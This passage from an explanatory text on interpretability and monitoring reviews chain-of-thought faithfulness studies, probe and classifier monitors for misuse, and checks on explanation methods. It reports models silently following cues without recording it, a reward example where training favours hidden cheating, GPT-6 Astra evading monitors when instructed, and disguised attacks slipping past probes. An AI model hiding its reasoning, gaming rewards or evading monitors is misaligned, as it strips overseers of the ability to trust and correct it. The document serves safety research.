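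The researchers then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is stricter than checking for a mention, because a model can write that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side as if it had chosen that side on the merits. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

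A low recording rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate how often a model follows it silently:

$$\text{silent rate} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record the decision}).$$

The silent rate is the share of all answers that follow the cue without the reasoning recording that decision. If half of the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, the silent rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. On every model, the silent rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

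Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Telling models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the difference between tool results and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models acknowledged cues in the user's message less often.

Reading the reasoning also did little to help detect answers that catered to the user's preference. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detected them with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 when it read both the reasoning and the answer. Without the reasoning, its AUC fell by at most 0.019, and for tool results the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, slightly more, raising its AUC by 0.020 to 0.027.

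Reasoning can also mislead readers about what the model will do next. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning looked safe but the final response was harmful in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. Language models that read the reasoning predicted harmful responses with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.88. The best probes reached 0.93 to 0.97, although they had the advantage of labelled examples from the model they were monitoring. Even probes caught only about 40% of the harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

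### Tasks that need written steps

A chain of thought is more likely to be informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do before it produces the next token. For a calculation that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

Suppose someone writes 20 pages a day and wants to finish three books of 400 pages each. A small model might write 3 × 400 = 1,200 and then 1,200 / 20 = 60 days. A researcher can change the first result to 1,400 and let the model continue from there. If the model now answers 70, it is using the written result. If it still answers 60, it got the answer some other way.

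Writing out reasoning can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the task. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) report in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* that a model with one billion parameters solved 61.9% of a set of school maths problems when trained to write out its steps, compared with 25.5% when trained to answer directly. On commonsense questions, written reasoning lowered its accuracy from 68.3% to 62.9%.

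The same difference appeared in tests with planted hints. In maths, the final answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time when a hint had changed the answer, and 4% of the time when it had not. On commonsense questions, the nearest equivalent was giving an answer that the reasoning never mentioned, which happened 26% of the time when a hint had changed the answer and 7% when it had not. A model can usually write a plausible argument for any of several commonsense answers, but it cannot reach a different number by calculating correctly.

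A hint can also make the reasoning unnecessary. In a sample of 100 questions, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found a reasoning step that affected the answer in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% with one.

Written steps can leave out something important even when the model needs them to reach its answer. The bank's model may have to write out a calculation of what an applicant can afford, and its recommendation may depend on that calculation. But if the model assumes higher living costs because of her postcode, the calculation can be correct without showing where that assumption came from. More capable models can also do more steps without writing them down, so a task that requires one model to write out its steps may not require the next one to.

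### Rewards that act on the reasoning

Training that rewards models only for their final answers has not made their written reasoning reliably honest. In Young's account of the Anthropic study, this training made models mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models were trained to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Penalizing bad behaviour that appears in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide it. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a programming test and loses 1 point if a monitor detects signs of cheating in its reasoning. If honest attempts succeed half the time, they earn 0.5 points on average. Cheating openly earns 0, and cheating without writing about it earns 1. Training will therefore favour hidden cheating. Ferreira and colleagues cite two 2025 studies as evidence that training against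 a monitor can make reasoning less revealing.

Developers can also train models to acknowledge the cues that influenced them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

### GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, as quoted by the trade publication The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

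The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra sometimes succeeded. The evidence does not show that Astra hides its intentions in ordinary use, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning within ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the idea that hard tasks force a model to write its steps down. But it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

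Astra's looped architecture passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation between one written token and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read their models' reasoning.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models already do their intermediate reasoning without words. Such a model feeds a row of activations directly into its next step instead of choosing a token and reading it back. This takes fewer steps, but leaves no text of the reasoning for people to read.

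Ferreira and colleagues compared written reasoning with two methods of this kind, CODI and SIM-CoT. They trained every model to exploit a hint containing the correct answer, so that each would do so often enough to study. They then trained two kinds of monitor to detect when the hint had changed the answer. One read the model's text output, which for CODI and SIM-CoT was only the final answer, and the other was a probe on the model's activations. The table gives their AUCs on datasets not used for training.

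| How the model reasons | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | Commonsense, text monitor | Commonsense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Losing the written steps made detection somewhat harder in maths, where the steps had been informative, but made little difference to the text monitor on commonsense questions. On maths problems like those in training, a monitor trained on translations of the vectors into words worked about as well as reading written steps. On commonsense questions, the translations were mostly unreadable.

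Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is in words. This is encouraging for a developer, who can train a probe, but less so for the bank, which rents its model and can't read its activations. The experiment also covers only one small model and one type of hint, and the researchers had to train the model to rely on hints.

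### Asking for an explanation afterwards

The easiest way to judge an explanation that a model gives after its answer is to check whether it predicts what the model would do with a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that called a function with the inputs "max" and "min". The model gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". A good explanation of the error would therefore mention the input names.

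An automated agent collected thousands of such cases by finding odd behaviour and testing 5 to 15 changes to each prompt. The researchers used the results to train models to give yes-or-no predictions of whether a given change would alter their own behaviour. Training improved these predictions substantially, even on prompts from a new source and on planted hints that were not used in training.

This does not mean that the models had learned to observe their own workings. Two models trained on data about each other predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as they predicted their own. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether models have privileged access to their own states, but in these tests a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another informed model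 did.

Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The training raised a 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy on planted hints from 0.59 to 0.68 but did not help an 8-billion-parameter model. Explanations of other behaviour helped weak language models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

### How far to rely on the text

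Anyone can read a written explanation, and getting one usually requires no labelled data or access to weights. It can also contain ideas the reader would not have thought of. If the bank's model writes that it distrusts self-employed applicants, the developer has a hypothesis to test and did not have to train a sparse autoencoder to find it.

A missing admission is much weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose a cue influences 30 of 100 recommendations, and the reasoning includes an admission in 70% of those 30 cases and in no others. Of the 79 recommendations without an admission, the cue influenced 9, or about 11%. If the reasoning includes an admission in only 25% of the influenced cases, the rate found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints, the share is 24%. The loan officer then learns little from a missing admission, since the share was 30% before she read the reasoning.

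The loan officer may not see the reasoning at all, because some providers hide it or show only a summary, which can omit the relevant sentence. In Young's experiment, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that in 55.4% of cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, so the bare replies may just follow that instruction. In either case, a reader who sees only the answer misses the admission. She can still run a paired test on the postcode.

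## One-time analysis and continuous monitoring

Researchers who study a model once can use methods that would be too slow for live traffic. Barez and colleagues describe early studies in which people inspected single neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. The developer of the loan scorer can similarly spend two weeks training a sparse autoencoder and reading files, and she can drop any feature that turns out to mean nothing.

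A monitor has to process every input, usually in a fraction of a second and without human help until it raises an alert. It also has to keep working when the inputs change. A monitor can repeat the same mistake thousands of times a day, whereas a mistake in a one-time analysis wastes an afternoon of the developer's time.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a language-model service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alerts a day and 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alert, checking one day's alerts takes about 336 hours.

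In general, if a share $b$ of requests is harmful, and the monitor catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

When harmful requests are this rare, catching more of them hardly affects precision. Even a monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms a day and raises precision to about 47%. A high AUC does not guarantee such a low rate, because the AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds and a deployed monitor uses only one or two.

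A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is also hard to verify. The operator needs about 30,000 harmless requests without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

### Thresholds and staged checks

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more harmful requests, so the right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

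The weights of 50 for ordinary false alarms and 5 for missed attacks can mislead because they apply to rates. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in ordinary false alarms counts as much as a rise of one percentage point in missed attacks. In the example above, one missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the weights seem to put false alarms first.

If the monitor uses little compute and is therefore fairly inaccurate, there may be no threshold that is good enough. The usual solution is to run this first check on every request and send only the suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute. Suppose the first check flags 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, so it passes on about 50,000 requests. If the second check then flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 0.2% of the harmless ones, the result is about 90 true alerts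 and 100 false ones. Precision is again about 47%, and the second check has run on only 5% of the traffic.

This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. The harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones most easily confused with harmful ones. If the second check wrongly flags 2% of them instead of 0.2%, it produces 1,000 false alarms and precision falls to 8%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a system of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange, and when its score is high, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text. The final score combines both. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores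 did with each other. This suggests that the probe picks up different signals, which helps explain why the combination does better than either check alone.

The probe takes far less computation than a separate model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

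The system ran on real traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on for a resource-intensive check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At a million requests a day, that would be 55,000 checks and 500 alerts. If 100 of those requests were harmful, at least 400 of the alerts would be false.

An earlier version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The new system used 3.5% as much computation as a system of the earlier type, while a cascade of two language models without a probe used 27.8% as much. That cascade flagged slightly less traffic (0.036%) than the new system, so the probe's clearest advantages were lower computation and better resistance to attacks.

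### The Gemini probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that contained entire code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Simple probes failed badly on these prompts because they average their scores over all tokens. If each harmful token scores 10 and each harmless one scores −1, a request with 20 harmful tokens out of 100 averages 1.2 and triggers an alert at a threshold of 0. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and there is no alert.

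Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens then has 900,000 chances for one token to score highly by accident. As a compromise, the researchers averaged the scores in every window of ten neighbouring tokens and took the highest average.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
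|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting of tokens) | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 1.88% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 3.94% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

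Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.34% of long attacks. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations for the full set of long prompts do not fit in the processors' memory.

The window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Its weighted error on the test data was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the two are combined, the probe decides alone if its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and some combinations beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain.

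These results helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. The window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests in the tests. At a million requests a day, that would mean about 7,000 false alarms, so each alert needs a further check before anyone acts on it. The probe also missed 42% of the disguised attacks, which another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

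### Alerts that give a reason

An alert from these probes is only a score, so a reviewer has to read the request to find out what caused it. That may be impractical with a prompt of 900,000 tokens. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built monitors with rules that a person can read. Their program converts the features of a sparse autoencoder into yes-or-no facts, such as whether a feature was active anywhere in the text or at its last token. It then looks for a short rule that combines a few of these facts. For example, a spam rule uses one feature for offers and another for personal forms of address. It flags "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John", because the second message ends with a name.

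On 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, GateWatch's rules used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.49% of the time. A probe with access to all 16,384 features of one autoencoder reached 81.66%, and the best probe on raw activations reached 83.84%. This comparison favours GateWatch because its rules could use every layer and token, while the probes used only the last token at one layer. With the same access, GateWatch was 7.64 percentage points less accurate than the autoencoder probe.

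The rules beat the autoencoder probe by 2.57 points on tasks where the label depended on what the text mentioned, such as spam or clickbait detection. They trailed it by 5.58 points on tasks that depend on how sentences relate to each other, such as recognizing a paraphrase.

GateWatch's clearest advantage is that it can run many monitors at once on one server. With 1,000 monitors running, the language model kept 97–98% of its normal speed. In the most demanding setting, 1,000 small neural-network or autoencoder probes reduced the model's speed to 66–81% of normal. With logistic regression in the same efficient set-up as GateWatch, the model kept 95–96% of its speed. Much of the gain therefore comes from the engineering. These tests included artificial monitors and measured only speed and memory.

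An accuracy of about 80% is far too low for detecting rare events. If errors were equally common in both classes, a GateWatch rule would wrongly flag about 200,000 of a million harmless requests. GateWatch rules are better suited to sorting common cases, such as routing support tickets, or to helping a reviewer understand an alert from a more accurate monitor. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand these rules better than the largest weights of an ordinary probe. The automatically generated feature names are also sometimes wrong.

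In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays compared readable and unreadable monitors for AI agents. Just before each step, one probe predicted whether the agent needed a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk. Looking up a balance sheet is low-risk, for example, and sending an email is high-risk. They trained one set of probes on raw activations and another on autoencoder features, then tested both sets, without adjusting them, on data similar to the training data and on a new benchmark.

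| Prediction and model | Raw activations, similar data | Autoencoder features, similar data | Raw activations, new benchmark | Autoencoder features, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Tool needed, Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Risk level, GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 90.3% | 52.2% | 46.6% |
| Risk level, Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

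On similar data, raw activations gave better predictions every time. The risk scores look better than they are, because about 89% of the tool calls used to test the autoencoder probe on GPT-OSS were low-risk. A monitor that always answered "low" would have come within two points of the probe's 90.3% accuracy.

Tatsat and Shater still prefer the autoencoder probes for audits because a reviewer can see which features contributed to an alert. The risk features have fairly informative labels, such as "password generation", but the labels for the tool-need features are less informative. The strongest tool-need features on GPT-OSS were labelled with terms such as "numerical values" and "legal and formal language", which hardly explain why an agent should have looked something up. Removing the ten strongest features changed the probe's decision in four of ten cases, which shows that the probe depends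 on them but not that the agent does.

Base rates are much less of a problem for the tool-need probe because about half of the steps required a tool. When the autoencoder probe on GPT-OSS predicted that a tool was needed, it was right 77% of the time, even though it wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that needed none. It also flagged about three quarters of the cases in which the agent skipped a tool call it should have made. An operator could use such alerts to make the agent reconsider, and a false alert would do little harm.

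### Feature attributions as a warning of drift

The operator of the loan scorer wants to know whether the model is still accurate, but a loan approved today may take a year to default. Until then he can only watch the applications and the model's response to them. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that calculates SHAP values for live data and compares the ranking of the features with their ranking in the training data.

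Monitoring attributions can reveal a problem earlier than monitoring accuracy when true outcomes arrive late and the problem alters what drives the predictions. Suppose the bank changes its form so that applicants enter the time in their current job in months instead of years. An applicant with five years in a job is now scored as having 60, and the SHAP values for that field jump the same day. The damage would not show in repayment records for about a year. If outcomes arrive the next day, measuring accuracy directly is simpler and safer.

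*FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) compares the most important features before and after a change by their overlap and their rank agreement. Suppose the top four were income, debt, missed payments and job tenure, and are now debt, income, missed payments and postcode. Three features appear on both lists and five appear on at least one, so the overlap (Jaccard similarity) is 3/5, or 0.6. Only missed payments has kept its place, so the rank agreement is 1/4. The operator sets a minimum for each measure and gets an alert when either falls below its minimum.

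Rank agreement treats every change of place alike. SageMaker's tool uses a score called NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the list. If $a_i$ is the importance in the training data of the feature that now ranks $i$-th, the score is

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the original order}}.$$

With importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, swapping the top two features lowers the score from 1 to 0.91, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.98.

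SHAP rankings can also remain stable while a model's performance falls, as Zafar and colleagues found when they added noise to the inputs of tree-based models, including one trained on the COMPAS data on reoffending. In some cases, false positives rose sharply for a protected group without any change in the attributions. This is plausible because a model that depends mainly on income still does so when the income figures are wrong. The researchers chose some of the noise to cause a large drop in performance, so the experiment shows that attributions can stay the same when a model gets worse, but not how often this happens.

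Attributions cannot reveal a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. If a recession makes borrowers with the same files default twice as often, the scorer receives the same inputs and gives the same scores, so the SHAP values are identical. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which uses no labels. The method trains a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. If the classifier succeeds on held-out examples, the distribution of attributions has changed, even if the ranking is the same.

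*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) cites artificial examples in which tracking attributions worked better than tracking the inputs. It also warns that performance doesn't necessarily fall when an important feature shifts, because the model may be robust to that shift, so monitoring can produce false warnings. For instance, if wealthy applicants become wealthier but the scorer treats all high incomes alike, its predictions don't change.

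Zafar and colleagues therefore combine attributions with two other signals. One detects changes in the inputs as a whole, and the other estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, but neither identifies the cause of a problem. If the model's probabilities are reliable, predictions made with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time, so a fall in average confidence suggests a fall in accuracy. A recession would make this accuracy estimate wrong too, because the probabilities themselves would be wrong.

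Their system calls for an audit if any of its four checks raises an alert. This catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and the checks are independent, the operator faces a needless audit in about 19% of weeks. Zafar and colleagues also avoid LIME for this purpose, because the operator could not tell its random variation from drift.

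### Keeping a monitor accurate

Updating a model can break a probe that monitors its activations. Training changes the model's weights, so the same request produces different activations and the probe's scores may shift. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution and the operator has set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If an update raises all these scores by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to about 0.064%, which would increase 100 false alarms a day to about 640.

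The operator can prepare for this by keeping a fixed set of labelled requests and running it through each new version before release. If harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, only the threshold needs adjusting; otherwise, the probe needs retraining. A readable monitor may also need new feature names, since Tatsat and Shater caution that features may change identity between versions of a model. GateWatch needs a sparse autoencoder trained for the model it monitors. A classifier that reads only text avoids these problems, although its error rates may still change if the new model writes differently.

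New kinds of input can have the same effect as an update. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a probe for harmful responses on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUC on Gemma-4-12B was 0.307, which is worse than guessing, so changing the threshold could not have fixed it. They kept the probe and trained a small classifier on how its scores changed during the model's reasoning. This raised the AUC to 0.802 with labels from the original dataset and to 0.933 with labels from the new one.

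These labels need not always come from the model's own responses, which take a lot of work to generate and judge. Chrabąszcz and colleagues got similar results by taking texts that already had labels and using a template to ask the model whether each one was harmful. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained this way reached an AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.972 for one trained on the model's own reasoning and responses.

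Labels for missed cases are the hardest to get. Reviewers label the requests that the monitor flags, so they learn about false alarms but not about misses. In the earlier example, the monitor misses 10 harmful requests a day out of a million, so a random sample of unflagged requests would rarely contain one. Reviewing requests that score just below the threshold is more productive, as is regularly submitting known attacks to check that the monitor still catches them.

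### Turning a finding into a monitor

Kramár and colleagues note that researchers first used probes to find out what information a network contains, and only later to watch for misuse. The developer of the loan scorer might make the same change after discovering that the model often misjudges seasonal workers, using the probe she already has for detecting them to send their applications to a loan officer.

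Her study probably used equal numbers of seasonal and other workers. If the probe classifies 95% of each group correctly, then 95% of the files it flags in the study belong to seasonal workers. But if only 2% of real applicants are seasonal workers, that share falls to 28% in service. She has to choose the threshold again using the true proportion, and decide whether loan officers have time for the extra files.

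A study can analyse a whole conversation after labelling it as harmful, but a monitor that stops a language model's harmful answers also has to assess each part as the model writes it. The opening of a harmful answer may be the same as that of a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and gave most weight to the places where it predicted harm most confidently. The probe could then treat a harmless opening as harmless, and a single odd token was less likely to stop a legitimate answer.

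The choice of token causes a similar problem. In a finished text, a researcher can read the activations at one chosen position. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead applied a probe at each new token, its estimated probability changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so an alert could appear and disappear within a few words. Pooling the activations of all tokens so far made the estimate much steadier.

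Even a stable monitor can fail if people change their behaviour in response to it. If loan officers ask more questions of every applicant who mentions seasonal work, some applicants will describe their jobs differently, and their applications will no longer contain the wording the probe was trained on. The developer can check for this by running the monitor silently for a few weeks, then comparing applications from before and after officers start to act on its alerts.

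## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

The developer of the loan scorer explains the same refusal with LIME and with SHAP. LIME ranks home ownership first and SHAP ranks income first. Both lists look reasonable, so she needs a way to check which, if either, describes the scorer.

### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists whose jobs include explaining models. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They didn't expect the scores themselves to match, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

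The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods, using enough samples to rule out random noise as the cause. For a neural network trained on the seven features of the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For a news classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both scored the same large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

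In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and the product of gradient and input in 7.0% of its pairs. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third were that the explanation matched intuition, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

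*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they calculate the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of altering inputs. The gradient and the integrated gradient in the earlier debt example did not meet this condition, so they differed even though both were correct. The developer should compare the settings of her two methods before deciding that one is wrong.

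Explanation methods can also agree only partly. In a credit-risk model studied in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features. They put about 71% of pairs of these features in the same order (Kendall correlation 0.43), compared with 50% expected by chance. With only eight features, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

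Some disagreement between explanations comes from differences between the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, at least one of the top three SHAP features differed. If the bank replaces its scorer, an applicant may get the same refusal for different reasons, and each explanation may be correct for the model it describes.

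*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it. Once agreement is a training target, it is much weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Six checks and what they can support

The developer can test each method instead of choosing one by preference. How much testing she needs depends on the kind of claim she makes. A descriptive claim is that a pattern exists, for example that a dictionary feature is active on files with irregular income. A correlational claim is that two things are correlated, such as the scorer's activations and self-employment. A causal claim is that changing one thing changes another.

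| Check | Sign of failure | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the method with another seed or a slightly different input | The leading features change but the prediction does not | Descriptive: the result is not an accident of one run |
| Compare it with a baseline that ignores the model | The baseline does equally well | Correlational: the explanation carries information about the model |
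| Randomise the model's weights | The explanation hardly changes | Correlational: the explanation depends on what the model learned |
| Remove the parts that supposedly matter | The output changes no more than after removing random parts | Causal, for that kind of removal |
| Plant a known cause in a test model | The method misses it | Causal, for the test model |
| Ask people to predict the model's output | The explanation does not help them | Descriptive: the explanation conveys how the model behaves |

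The early checks generally cost less, so she can drop a method that fails them before she pays for retraining or a human study.

### Repetition and baselines

Suppose LIME gives income a score of 0.10 and debt a score of 0.08, and each score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, debt will outrank income in about a third of runs. The developer can report that both matter, but not that income matters more.

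Seed noise also affects comparisons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped ages into bins and measured how much the explanations changed. With five or more equally wide bins, binning changed LIME's scores less than rerunning LIME did, but it changed Kernel SHAP's scores more than rerunning Kernel SHAP did. LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as Kernel SHAP's, so its result may reflect noise hiding a real effect rather than robustness to binning.

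Some methods always give the same explanation for the same input, so the developer learns something only by changing the input. She might raise an applicant's income by 1% or, for a language model, paraphrase the prompt. She should also check the prediction, because if the small change moves the score a lot, the explanation ought to change too.

A stable explanation can still have nothing to do with the model. A useful baseline for the loan scorer is a list of the features that correlate most strongly with default in the bank's records. If this list predicts the scorer's responses as well as SHAP does, SHAP has added nothing. Partly random sparse autoencoders and control tasks for probes serve the same purpose.

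### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of the pixels that influenced its output should change too.

When researchers randomised a network's layers, the maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that a late layer responds to. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised, so it cannot help anyone debug a model. Its maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using any model.

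The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and the correlation that included signs fell to zero almost immediately. One reason the outline remained visible is that, with a black baseline, black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are.

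In a related test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. An explanation that is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels cannot describe the relationship between images and their true labels.

Failing these tests is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images, and that guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing proves little on its own, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless scores would pass too. An auditor who can only send queries cannot run the weight test on the bank's scorer, but she can run it on a similar model of her own.

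### The trap in removal tests

If the missed payment and the debt caused a refusal, removing them should lower the predicted risk. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top features}),$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only the top features}).$$

Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.60, which falls to 0.25 without the two features and to 0.55 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

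A file with missing entries, or a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, is out-of-distribution, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because the removed parts mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour cut an image network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network had never learned to use it in that form.

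They also built a dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking by removing the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy soon fell, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

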